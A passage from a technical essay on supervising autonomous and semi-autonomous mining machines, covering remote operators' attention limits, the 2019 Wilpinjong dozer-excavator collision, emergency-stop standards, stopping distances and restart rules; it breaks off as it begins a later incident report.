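Remote operators lose some of the cues they would have at the machine. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that people supervising underground loaders remotely may not feel how rough a road is, and so may let the loaders drive at speeds that lead to more unplanned repairs. At automated longwalls, operators in the surface control room can't feel the machine vibrate or hear its cutting heads. Some cues still reach operators by accident. One loader operator could tell the bucket had reached the ground because the camera picture shook.

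Restoring every lost cue may not be worthwhile. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe trials of remotely driven dozers in which picture quality had the largest influence on performance and motion cues added no benefit. But those trials tested how well people drove, and a jolt might still help an operator notice that a dozer has hit something.

Remote drivers find it hard to judge speed, acceleration and depth, according to *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), and *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) adds that delay and poor video also reduce their awareness. Electrek (2026) reports three crashes of Tesla robotaxis while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, an operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 13 km/h, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 14 km/h. A safety monitor was behind the wheel both times, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the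 slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Misjudged distance is a plausible cause, but network delay or a steering mistake could also cause such crashes.

People given more camera views may not look at them all. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of 12 people who watched recordings of two robots, with three camera views of each, for eight minutes. They looked mostly at a few of the six views. They switched to the other robot more often than expected when it was handling something, and less often than expected when it was driving or idle. The participants were beginners, had no particular danger to look for and had to talk aloud as they watched, so professionals may look at different views. If the pattern holds in mining, though, a dozer that is only reversing will attract little attention.

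Remote operators can also see the right thing and misunderstand it. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", so the agent did not have to find the danger unaided. The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the weather was clear and nobody crashed. Investigators had not determined the cause by March. The agent might have been misled by several other cars that had already driven past the bus, or the signals might have been hard to make out in the pictures.

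Understanding a danger is even harder when the necessary facts are spread over several people or the map is wrong. In 2018, an autonomous drill crossed into a manned area because somebody had entered its new boundary incorrectly. The drill's position would have looked correct against that boundary, and workers nearby noticed the problem.

To foresee a collision, the operator has to know where both the machine and the person are going. The operator can usually look up the machine's next move because the software has planned it, but people's plans are seldom in the software. If an excavator driver decides to work towards the dozers instead of away from them, the operator will know only if the driver says so or the excavator appears on a screen the operator is watching.

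### The collision at Wilpinjong

All three steps failed on 27 May 2019 at Wilpinjong, Peabody Energy's open-cut coal mine in New South Wales. The fullest account is the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019).

The mine used semi-autonomous dozers to push away the rock covering the coal. They worked in an area about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide, divided into 30 parallel lanes called slots. After each push, a dozer reversed to the back of its slot, close to the highwall, the steep face at the edge of the dig. An excavator with a driver cleaned up the ground there. Normally the excavator and the dozers worked in opposite halves of the area, separated by a windrow, or ridge of loose earth.

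A trainee was running three dozers from a trailer, with an experienced operator giving instruction. A fourth dozer was under maintenance. When the trainee selected a dozer, the pictures from its four cameras filled the main screen. A small side panel showed two pictures from each of the others.

The excavator driver spent part of the morning building a ridge along the top of the highwall and stopped for a meal at about 12.30. Afterwards he discussed the rest of the shift with the trainee and the instructor. He said he would scrape loose rock off the face and then move to the southern area. Nobody mentioned where each dozer was working, and he believed they had all moved south during his break.

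At 1.30 pm he started from the north and worked south between the highwall and the windrow. The windrow ended at slot 16, where one dozer was still pushing. The other two were about 50 metres further south. The trainee had been watching one of these until the other stopped pushing, then switched to the stopped one and began looking for the fault.

Meanwhile the dozer in slot 16 finished a push and reversed at about 7 km/h. The excavator moved past the end of the windrow into the slot, with its driver facing the highwall. At about 1.40 pm the dozer hit the back of the excavator and pushed it 1.5 metres sideways, against the foot of the highwall. It then ran into the excavator several more times as it kept driving towards its programmed position.

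The driver radioed the control room but could not get through because of the channel he was on and other radio traffic. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's first account, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), he had no other way to stop the dozer. By the time he changed channels and reached the operator, the dozer had stopped itself, about 14 seconds after the first contact.

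The dozer stopped because its tracks had been slipping for five seconds, which the control system treated as a fault. The system had not detected a collision. The excavator it hit weighed 120 tonnes and had a rock face behind it, so the dozer soon lost its grip. A light vehicle might not have offered enough resistance to make the tracks slip.

The driver was unhurt, but the collision had damaged the excavator's ladder and he needed help to get out. His excavator was the smallest model the mine used in the area, and its cab was at about the same height as the heavy steel box that holds the ripper at the back of the dozer, so contact at a different angle could have been much worse.

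### Why nobody saw the excavator

The excavator was missing from the operator's map because it did not carry the positioning system that the dozers used, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other system it carried. The mine had also drawn two digital boundaries around the area, but neither could keep two machines apart once both were inside. The outer one raised an alarm when a suitably equipped vehicle crossed it, and the inner one stopped any dozer that tried to leave.

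The cameras were still working when the collision happened. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined the images on the operator's screen from just before it and concluded that the information was available but the display did not help anyone notice it. They consider it entirely understandable that someone dealing with a fault on another dozer missed it. The instructor was also in the trailer, so experience alone did not prevent the danger being missed, although teaching also takes attention.

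The investigators, who included representatives of the mine, its workers and the regulator, concluded that the collision happened because the excavator had entered a slot in use. They listed many contributing causes, including these:

- There was no windrow at slot 16, and inspections had not picked up the gap. The dozers moved so often that the windrow was an unreliable barrier anyway.
- Heaped earth blocked the excavator driver's view of the dozer.
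- The discussion after the break did not cover the dozer in slot 16.
- Nobody had reset the cameras that overlooked the whole area, and their picture shared a screen with another system.
- Workers had not all received training in the latest procedures.
- The dozers had position tracking and collision avoidance, but the excavator did not.

The trainee's failure to notice the excavator is not among them. That seems right, because a safety system will eventually fail if it depends on somebody watching a small side panel during a fault.

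The mine's risk assessment had already identified better safeguards, including collision avoidance for manned machines working near the dozers, but the mine judged these engineering controls not reasonably practicable. Australian law requires companies to manage risks only so far as is reasonably practicable, so this judgement decided whether the excavator got the equipment. After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with proximity and stop systems, which were in place when the regulator reported in October. The report gives no costs, and the technology may have improved since the original assessment. Even so, a control that the mine could install within about four months was probably practicable before the collision.

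The operation had also grown from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to three in 2017 and four in 2018. The risk assessment for running several dozers did not consider whether more dozers moving more often called for further controls. The NSW Resources Regulator found no material breach of safety law in its first assessment, but it criticised the practice of assuming that existing controls are adequate because nothing has gone wrong yet. It argued that a mine should ask "why not?" when a better control exists.

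### How often a glance comes in time

A careful operator can easily miss a short danger. Suppose an operator looks at three machines in turn, for 20 seconds each. A danger that is visible for ten seconds at one machine can appear and pass while the operator is looking at the other two. A dozer moving at 7 km/h covers about 19 metres in those ten seconds.

The operator watches each machine for 20 seconds in every 60. They will see a danger if it appears during those 20 seconds, or if it appears in the ten seconds beforehand and is still visible when they turn to that machine. That makes 30 seconds out of 60, or a 50% chance of seeing it.

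An operator who sees the danger just before the collision cannot react in time. If the operator needs five seconds to react, the danger must appear during the look or no more than five seconds before it. With one 20-second look per minute, that is 25 seconds out of 60, or about 42%.

| How the operator looks | Danger seen at all | Seen with five seconds to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Four machines, 20 seconds each | 38% | 31% |
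| Three machines, 20 seconds each | 50% | 42% |
| Two machines, 20 seconds each | 75% | 63% |
| Three machines, 10 seconds each | 67% | 50% |
| Three machines, 5 seconds each | 100% | 67% |
| Three machines, one with a fault that takes 60 seconds per round | 30% | 25% |

The last row is closest to Wilpinjong. It gives the chance of seeing a danger at either of the two working machines while the operator keeps returning to the faulty one. If the operator never looks away from the fault, the chance is zero until they have fixed it.

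These figures are upper limits, because they assume that operators notice everything on the screen they are looking at. If they notice only 80% of dangers, the 42% falls to 33%. Shorter looks appear to be the easiest improvement, but operators then lose more time to switching. They may also see an excavator in a five-second look but not have time to realise that it is in the wrong place.

### What experience changes

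Experienced operators may understand a picture faster, and they may also judge differently when to act. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with moderate experience and five experts) to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Each watched four recorded runs in which the robot got stuck or chose a poor route. They could step in once per run by setting a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much more of the tunnels the robot explored.

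Novice operators stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. Experts gave the robot more time to recover by itself, and when they did act, they pointed it away from the obstacle. Novices sometimes sent it into a narrow tunnel where it struggled.

The robot explored more after help from experts or moderately experienced people than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for the moderately experienced group, although only 19 people gave ratings. A trainee's confidence is therefore a poor reason to leave them unsupervised.

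In one run the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake came late, when it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one. Because it kept moving, nothing looked obviously wrong, and only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake. The dozer at Wilpinjong also looked normal, because it was reversing as planned.

The study measured exploration rather than safety, so its results do not mean that operators should wait longer. A robot stuck in an empty tunnel can wait without harming anyone, but when a machine is reversing towards a person, the novices' early reaction is safer. The differences between groups are also less certain than reported, because the analysis appears to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person made four, and because there were only five experts.

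Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. Such a request would not have prevented the collision at Wilpinjong, because the dozer detected a problem only after it had hit the excavator.

### Larger views, alerts or fewer machines

A larger or better picture mainly helps people see what is in front of them. After the collision, Wilpinjong gave the aerial camera its own screen in the control room. An overview like this does more than enlarge the picture of one machine, because it could show an excavator approaching a slot whichever dozer the operator had selected. But an operator absorbed in a fault may not look at it.

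Alerts can bring the operator's attention back. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested them on 25 people, mostly students with military training, who protected a simulated convoy using three drones. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main screen, and the system showed a message, a change of colour or a flashing box only if they had not looked at an important change within three seconds. This limits the alarm overload that troubled operators at Northparkes.

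Participants scored higher with the alerts on average, but only those who had them in their second session showed a clear gain. Practice could produce this pattern even if the alerts helped everyone. If alerts and practice each add ten points, people who get the alerts second improve by 20, while people who get them first lose ten points when the alerts are removed and gain ten from practice, for no net change. Alternatively, the alerts may help only people who already know the task. Testing separate groups with and without alerts would show which explanation is right.

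The alerts did not significantly shorten the time people took to decide what to do after an interruption. In interviews, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the alerts, so it is unclear how the alerts improved their scores. The alerts appeared only on the main screen, so someone looking at another display could miss them. Jei and colleagues are now testing sounds.

In the example with three machines, an alert after three seconds would leave seven of the ten seconds, so an operator who responded within two would still meet the five-second margin. That is better than any of the looking patterns in the table, but it works only for dangers that the system can detect. At Wilpinjong the control system could not detect the excavator, so no alert could have warned of it. If the system had been able to locate the excavator, it could have stopped the dozer without waiting for a person. Alerts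 are more useful when a machine detects something that it cannot interpret, though the person may also interpret it wrongly, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

Giving each operator fewer machines does not depend on detection. Going from three machines to two raises the chance of seeing the danger in time from 42% to 63%, and the crews at Northparkes found three loaders less tiring than four. The gain is much smaller during a fault. If one machine takes 60 seconds per round, the chance of seeing a danger at another in time is 31% with two machines and 25% with three. Pausing the other machines while the operator deals with a fault would protect people better than removing one machine from the group, because a parked dozer cannot reverse into anyone. The mine would lose a few minutes of production each time, and the operator would need to be sure that the dozers had stopped.

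## How a stop command works and how long it takes

A machine can stop because equipment detects a problem or because a person orders it to. Either way, it keeps moving until the equipment or person detects the danger, the command arrives and the brakes bring it to a halt. Depending on the route the command takes, a stop can take one second or 15.

### Halts that need no person

The most direct stop command comes from the machine's own detection system. In *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining*, Ishimoto and Hamada (2020) describe trucks built by their employer, Hitachi. The trucks stop when an onboard sensor detects an obstacle, when they leave their route or when they detect a fault in their own systems. The command never leaves the truck, so a network failure cannot block it.

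However, the sensors need a clear view, and they do not detect obstacles equally well in every direction. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that trucks detect obstacles poorly in reverse and have hit objects behind them. In October 2018, an autonomous drill rig moving to a new site hit a parked light vehicle, and the mine took its other autonomous machines out of service while it tested their detection systems.

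A Hitachi truck also stops before the end of its current section of road if it has not received permission to enter the next one. This is safe because a lost message causes an unnecessary halt instead of a collision.

A proximity stop compares the positions of two machines, so it can work even when a heap of earth hides one from the other. Each machine must determine its own position, and at least one must transmit its position. In October 2018, a worker went to recover an autonomous truck that had stopped on a ramp. The worker started the truck and drove it manually into the path of a passing truck. The first truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver of the delay. The trucks collided although, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, every component had worked as intended.

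Losing communications can also stop a machine. *Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments*, by Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punnekkat, describes a design for a mine tunnel in which a device called a safety controller continuously sends the machines a signal, known as a heartbeat. The machines stop when the heartbeat stops. Pressing an emergency button interrupts the heartbeat, and so does a breakdown of the safety controller.

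The designer has to decide how long a machine should wait for a missing heartbeat before stopping. A truck at 40 km/h travels 11 metres during a one-second wait and 33 metres during a three-second wait. A shorter wait stops the truck sooner but causes more halts when the network drops out briefly. Those halts also carry risks. At Jimblebar, Pascoe and colleagues found that network failures stopped trucks immediately and frequently made them leave their lanes.

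It can also be hard to tell from outside why a truck has stopped. WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* describes how two autonomous trucks halted at a Western Australian mine in December 2019 when a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Staff believed the trucks had lost communications, but in fact other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the control system was holding the trucks inside a protective "bubble" around them (WorkSafe WA, 2025).

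### Halts that a person orders

A controller can stop one truck or the whole fleet from the control room. The controller first has to see the danger or hear about it, and then the command has to cross the network. If the network has failed completely, the command cannot get through, but the trucks should already be stopping because they have lost communications. A slow network is more of a problem, because it may deliver enough messages to keep the trucks running while delaying the stop command.

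Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues list ways a stop command can become unsafe. The system may fail to send it or send it too late, the machine may not obey it, or the command may end too soon. Their design therefore requires every machine to report when it has stopped, since a controller would otherwise know only that they had pressed the button.

A worker in the pit can use a portable stop device only if they are carrying it, notice the danger and are within range. In Hitachi's system, manned vehicles have a stop switch that transmits straight to the trucks. The switch uses a separate radio system from the one that runs the fleet, so it still works if the main network fails.

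The same separate radio carries the manned vehicle's position. A truck close to the vehicle automatically slows down, which gives the driver more time to get out of the way or press the switch. This helps even when the driver has not noticed the truck.

The slowest way to stop a machine is usually to radio the control room. Workers did this to stop the straying drill in Western Australia on 27 May 2018. The drill was moving to another part of the drilling pattern, inside a boundary that staff had entered incorrectly, when it drove past a line of cones and came up behind a manned drill. Workers saw it and called the controller, who stopped it about 15 metres away. Nobody was hurt.

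This stop depended on workers looking in the right direction, reaching the controller and making clear which drill they meant. It also depended on the drill being slow. The incident summary does not give its speed, but at 2 km/h a drill takes 27 seconds to cover 15 metres. A haul truck at 40 km/h covers the same distance in less than 1.5 seconds, so a call to the controller would be a poor way to stop one.

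At Wilpinjong, the excavator driver's first radio call failed. He got through about 14 seconds after the first contact between the two machines, and by then the dozer had stopped by itself. Radio channels are most likely to be busy when something has gone wrong and several people want to report it.

### What the standards require

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the power that drives the machine's moving parts:

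- Category 0 cuts the power immediately, and the machine stops without further control.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine makes a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on afterwards.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. For a stationary machine such as a saw, cutting the power at once (category 0) may be the safest choice. A haul truck at 40 km/h has a lot of momentum and needs to steer while it brakes, so category 1, which keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, is a better model. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of the safety standard for autonomous mining machines (ISO 17757), similarly requires an electrical supply that can keep the machine's systems running until it has stopped safely.

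*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a person be able to trigger an emergency stop with a single action. The stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions, and the machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it. An emergency stop can supplement other safeguards but not replace them, because it works only if a person notices the danger in time.

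ISO 13850 does not cover braking, although braking can be part of an emergency stop. A truck can therefore have a stop button that meets the standard and still need far too much room to stop. The standard also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

For controls that use radio or infrared, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017) distinguishes an active stop, which a command triggers, from a passive stop, which happens when the machine no longer receives a valid signal. A portable device could use both. The active stop would be quicker, and the passive stop would still work if the device broke. But a passive stop can also halt the machines when a battery goes flat or a worker walks out of range.

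A fourth standard, ISO 13849, defines five performance levels for the reliability of a safety function, from a to e, based on the average rate of dangerous failures. For a stop system, a dangerous failure is one that would prevent the machine from stopping on command. The last column of the table applies the levels to an imaginary fleet of 50 trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year with its own stop system.

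| Performance level | Dangerous failures per system | Upper limit for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | fewer than 1 in 10,000 hours | 30 a year |
| b | fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 3 a year |
| c | fewer than 1 in 330,000 hours | about 1 a year |
| d | fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in about 3 years |
| e | fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in about 33 years |

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to meet at least performance level c. A level that looks very safe for one truck can still produce regular failures in a large fleet, though a failure harms someone only if they need the stop before maintenance staff find the fault.

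Designers choose the level based on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. A collision with a haul truck can kill. If people often work near the trucks and could hardly get out of the way, the level is e. If the trucks are slow enough to avoid, the level is d. Ishimoto and Hamada used this method for Hitachi's remote stop and approach speed limit but did not publish the resulting levels, because they depend on the mine and the design of the system.

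A performance level shows how reliably a stop works but not how quickly. ISO 17757 comes closer to dealing with speed. Its 2017 edition requires that people can stop every autonomous machine from a safe distance, and describes two systems for doing so:

- An all-stop system lets the operator of a remote control centre halt every machine under their control.
- A remote-stop system lets a person halt every machine within a set range of a portable device, or every machine in the autonomous operating zone. A mine needs one only if its risk assessment shows a need.

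After either kind of stop, an operator has to act before a machine can move again. The supplier's documents should, but do not have to, give the expected and maximum delays before the machine applies its brakes.

The current edition is ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It keeps separate clauses for the two systems. The French version, ISO's *Engins de terrassement et exploitation minière* (2019), lists the main changes since 2017. These include new brake tests and more on cybersecurity, but none concern stop systems, so the earlier requirements for stopping probably still apply in much the same form.

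Brake tests leave out most of the delay before a machine starts to brake. The test starts when the driver presses the pedal on a manned machine or, under the 2017 edition, when the brakes on an autonomous machine receive the command from the onboard computer. Neither this test nor the supplier's figure for the delay includes the time a person takes to notice the danger and reach the device or the radio. A mine has to work out the total delay itself, ideally by staging an emergency and measuring how far the machine travels.

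### The equipment fitted at Wilpinjong

After the 2019 collision, Wilpinjong fitted the excavator with two systems. The first tracks the excavator and the dozers by high-precision GPS. A dozer that comes within 25 metres of the point on which the excavator turns sets off an alert, and one that comes within 20 metres stops automatically. The system also stops a dozer if the excavator enters the slot where the dozer is working. According to the NSW Resources Regulator, this protection works whether the dozer is running by itself or an operator is driving it remotely.

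A dozer reversing at 7 km/h covers the five metres between the circles in about 2.6 seconds. An operator busy with another dozer is unlikely to respond in that time, so the automatic stop matters much more than the alert. With a one-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², the dozer would need about three metres to stop. The excavator's own body takes up some of the 20 metres, but the rest leaves a reasonable margin for a slower response or an error in position.

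The second system is the portable device, which any worker can use, for any reason, to stop all the semi-autonomous dozers within 400 metres. The opposite corners of the dozers' working area were about 330 metres apart, so a worker anywhere in an area of that size could stop every dozer in it without judging the distance.

The device would probably not have prevented the first impact in 2019, because the driver was turned toward the rock face and did not see the dozer coming. It could have ended the repeated impacts sooner than his radio calls did. The proximity stop could have halted the dozer before it reached him.

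The mine also introduced rules to support the equipment. Everyone who enters the area must carry a portable device and sign it out and back in. Before operations begin, control room staff must confirm that both systems work. Manned machines must stay at least two slots away from a dozer's active slot. Two slots are about 20 metres if the area's 30 slots are equally long.

With these systems in place, the mine no longer needs windrows (ridges of earth) to separate the machines. The proximity stop is a clear improvement on the windrows, which had been unreliable, but unlike them it depends on sensors, and a damaged sensor had already disabled one of the excavator's systems on the day of the collision. Without windrows, the mine depends much more on its daily checks and on keeping the excavator out of the area whenever its equipment is faulty.

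### How far a truck travels before it stops

The distances that suit a slow dozer are far too short for a haul truck. A truck first travels at full speed until its brakes begin to work, and then slows down. If it slows at a steady rate, the total distance is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A truck travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) covers 11 metres during a one-second delay before it starts to brake. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second (2 m/s²), it needs another 31 metres to stop, for a total of about 42 metres. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 1 m/s², the total is about 73 metres.

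These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular truck. The delays in the table are also assumptions, though the last is close to the delay at Wilpinjong.

| Total delay before braking | Example | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | The truck detects an obstacle | 42 m | 73 m |
| 3 seconds | A worker sees the danger and presses a portable device | 64 m | 95 m |
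| 6 seconds | A worker radios the controller, who answers at once | 98 m | 128 m |
| 15 seconds | The first radio call fails | 198 m | 228 m |

If noticing the danger and relaying the command take five seconds longer, the truck travels another 56 metres, which is more than the whole stopping distance of a truck that detects the danger itself on a good road. Better brakes cannot make up for this, because even a truck that stopped instantly when the command arrived would travel 67 metres during a six-second delay.

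Halving the speed to 20 km/h halves the distance the truck travels during the delay and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. With a one-second delay, the truck stops in about 13 metres instead of 42, or 21 instead of 73 on the slippery road. Hitachi's approach speed limit could therefore help as much as a faster stop button.

### The 2014 water-cart collision

An autonomous truck that detects an obstacle late may be unable to avoid it, as happened at Jimblebar in August 2014. The controller had directed the truck to turn right and drive round a loop to reach an excavator, and a manned water cart was coming the other way. WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* explains that the truck detected the cart in its path but could not avoid a collision because of its speed, about 40 km/h, and its response time. The water-cart driver suffered minor injuries,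 and the truck was badly damaged.

Under the assumptions in the table, the truck needed at least 42 metres of clear road when it detected the cart. The two vehicles were approaching each other, so if both were travelling at 40 km/h and braked equally well after one second, they would have needed about 84 metres between them. The report does not give the cart's speed or the distance at which the truck detected it.

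Braking one second earlier can make injuries less severe even when it cannot prevent a collision. If the truck had 30 metres left and braked at 2 m/s² after a one-second delay, it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 25 km/h. With a two-second delay, it would hit at about 35 km/h.

A stop button in the cart would have helped only if the cart's driver had recognised the danger before the truck detected it. That was unlikely, because the driver did not know where the truck would turn. A sign at the intersection, or a message that the new loop was open, could have warned the driver well before either vehicle needed to brake. Slowing the truck before it turned across the opposite lane would also have shortened its stopping distance.

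Late detection also contributed to the March 2016 collision with a water cart, in which the truck's wheels locked. The truck approached from the cart's offside, which impaired its view of the cart.

### Why hard braking can make things worse

A tyre generally grips best while it is turning. If the truck brakes so hard that its wheels lock, the tyres slide, steering has little effect and the truck may take longer to stop. Wheels lock at a much lower braking force on a wet road, so a command for maximum braking can make the truck slide out of its lane.

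In July 2017, an empty autonomous truck was descending a curved ramp in Western Australia at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It braked moderately, slowed to 9 km/h and stayed in its lane. Then it left its programmed path, which triggered a harder "critical" stop, and it slid left until it came to rest against a windrow. Engineers concluded that the truck had worked as designed. The investigation's first findings were that the ramp had too much water on it.

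The truck lost 38 km/h in about five seconds before the critical stop, an average deceleration of 2.1 m/s², then took four seconds to lose the last 9 km/h, an average of only 0.6 m/s². This comparison of the two kinds of braking is uncertain, because a speed measured at the wheels can be too low when the truck is sliding. The truck may also have been out of control before the harder braking began, so gentler braking might not have saved it.

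The ramp's 7-degree slope also made stopping harder, because gravity reduces a truck's downhill deceleration by about 1.2 m/s². A truck that could slow at 2 m/s² on level ground would manage only 0.8 m/s² on the ramp, and from 40 km/h it would need about 88 metres to stop, including the one-second delay. If a slippery surface limited the truck to 1 m/s² on level ground, it would speed up going down the ramp even with its brakes on.

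The truck that slid about 20 metres in February 2016 had first lost grip near an excavator, then returned to its lane and stayed there for about 45 metres. When it left the lane again, an automatic stop made it brake heavily, and it slid to a halt four metres outside the lane. In May 2018, a truck on a waste ramp slid from a wet surface onto a dry one, turned sideways and rolled onto its cab, which could have killed a driver inside.

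These slides can also cause collisions at low speed. In March 2019, after heavy rain at Jimblebar, an empty autonomous truck slid out of its lane into the path of a loaded one, and the two collided. One was travelling at about 14 km/h and the other at 27 km/h, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*.

Newer incidents suggest that slides are still common. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026), covering reports from one week in late February, lists five autonomous trucks that slid. Two ended up in the oncoming lane, and a third spun 180 degrees and slid about 75 metres. The summary does not give the cause of the slides or indicate whether the trucks were braking hard. It also lists a haul truck, not recorded as autonomous, that slid about 150 metres, so human drivers evidently lose control in such conditions too.

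When a person is in a truck's way, hard braking is usually the best response on a dry road, and on a wet one it may still reduce the force of a collision. But a truck that has only lost its connection on an empty road need not risk a slide. It could slow down gradually and brake fully only if its sensors detect an obstacle. The most reliable protection is to reduce speed before the road becomes slippery.

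### Stopping one machine or all of them

The risk of slides is one reason to stop only the machine that is causing the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each hard stop on a wet road has a 1% chance of making a truck slide. Stopping 25 trucks at once would then give a 22% chance that at least one of them slides. This calculation assumes that the trucks slide independently, but heavy rain might put a whole fleet at risk together.

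Stopping everything also costs production and can leave trucks blocking a road that an ambulance needs.

The argument for stopping everything is that the person who sees the danger may not know which machine to stop. A worker on foot may be unable to read a truck's number in dust or darkness, and a controller who hears about "the truck on the ramp" may see three there on the map. Asking which one takes several seconds, and a truck at 40 km/h travels 11 metres every second. Stopping the wrong truck is worse, because everyone may briefly believe the danger is over.

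A general stop also makes sense when the danger extends beyond one machine. In January 2018, lightning struck an autonomous truck in Western Australia and made a tyre explode. A worker saw it, an emergency call went out, and the mine stopped all its autonomous trucks and kept people at least 400 metres away. In the tunnel that Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues studied, machines share a single lane for five kilometres, so a machine that keeps moving could soon meet one that has stopped. In their design, every autonomous machine in the zone halts and the drivers of manned machines are told to stop.

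A stop that covers a set radius, like the one at Wilpinjong, is a compromise. The worker does not have to identify a machine, and distant machines can keep working. The radius has to be at least as long as the stopping distance. A device with a range of 100 metres cannot protect the person holding it from a truck that is heading straight towards them and needs 128 metres to stop. The range also has to allow for hills and pit walls that may weaken the signal.

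For a large fleet, it is probably best to let a worker's button halt every nearby truck at once, while the controller can stop either a single truck or the whole fleet. Trucks far from the danger could then brake more gently than those close to it. This would reduce slides, but only if the system can locate the danger. If it can't, it is safer to assume that the danger is close to every truck.

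## Overriding a stop and restarting the machine

When an autonomous truck stops, someone may have to approach it to inspect it, repair it or drive it away. Whether that is safe depends on what could make the truck move again. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's mines regulator at the time, defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues. Under this definition, being stationary is neither necessary nor sufficient for a truck to be in a safe state.

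### Paused, stopped or isolated

A truck in exception mode has stopped temporarily and can resume by itself when the cause disappears. It might stop because a light vehicle has crossed its path, then drive on once the vehicle has gone. A truck in suspended mode stays where it is until somebody deliberately releases it.

The semi-autonomous dozers at Wilpinjong have the second kind of halt. A dozer that fails to move as expected registers a fault and stays stopped until the operator selects and restarts it. After the 2019 collision, this kept the dozer from driving at the excavator again while the excavator's driver was still inside.

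Suspended mode is safer to approach than exception mode, but the person who releases the truck may be in a distant control room, unable to see a mechanic beside the wheel. Isolation protects the mechanic by cutting the machine off from its energy sources. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers the design of machinery, requires lockable isolators where reconnecting the energy could endanger someone. A mechanic who locks the isolator and keeps the key does not depend on the controller knowing they are there.

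A truck can still roll after it has been isolated. Mining Monthly's *The case of the driverless truck* describes a manned dump truck whose driver could not get the main access ladder to work. The driver restarted the truck, climbed down the emergency ladder and used the emergency stop and isolation switch at ground level. The truck then rolled forward about 50 metres, hit a windrow and rolled back about 17 metres. The New South Wales regulator said the truck was not in a fundamentally stable position.

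| Condition of the truck | What could make it move |
|---|---|
| Exception mode | The cause of the halt disappears |
| Suspended mode | Somebody releases it, perhaps from far away |
| Isolated but not stable | Gravity |
| Isolated and stable | Somebody removes the isolation and starts it |

### Why releasing a stop button must not restart the machine

An emergency stop must stay in effect until someone deliberately resets it. The European regulation also requires that releasing the device only permit a restart, not cause one, so starting the machine takes a separate action.

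Suppose two people are working on opposite sides of a haul truck and one of them presses a stop button. That worker later moves away and releases the button, but cannot see the other worker. If releasing the button restarted the truck, the truck could run over the other worker. A separate start command gives somebody the chance to check the whole area first, and to check whether the truck's old task still makes sense, since the road ahead may have closed.

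Caterpillar's *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012) describes an early portable stop device with a range of about 300 metres. Getting a truck going again takes three steps:

1. The worker who sent the stop presses a reset button, which ends the stop signal. Nobody can do this from another device. The truck stays where it is.
2. The worker presses a "clear" button. The truck has recorded every device that told it to stop, and it needs a clear signal from each of them.
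3. The controller gives the truck a new assignment. It does not go back to its old one by itself.

If both workers in the example had pressed their buttons, the truck would not restart until both had cleared their stops. But a device may break, or a worker may go home without clearing the stop. The mine then needs a way to release the truck without that device, and whoever releases it has to find out whether the missing worker is safe.

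The European regulation exempts the travelling function of mobile machinery from its section on stopping, which contains the rule on stop buttons. A separate section on starting still requires a deliberate action to restart a machine after any stoppage, but it lets a machine in automatic mode restart without one if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A truck with an exception mode would need that allowance.

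Pauses that end by themselves are hard to avoid in a large fleet. Suppose a controller has 25 trucks, each truck pauses four times an hour for passing traffic, and checking and releasing a truck takes 30 seconds. The controller would spend 50 minutes of every hour on releases, and would soon be approving them without looking. The danger of pauses that end by themselves is that people can mistake one for a stop that will last.

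### Significant Incident Report 286

On 29 December 2019, two operators at an open-pit mine in Western Australia made that mistake while boarding two autonomous trucks. The main account is *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) by DMIRS, the department that then regulated the state's mines.

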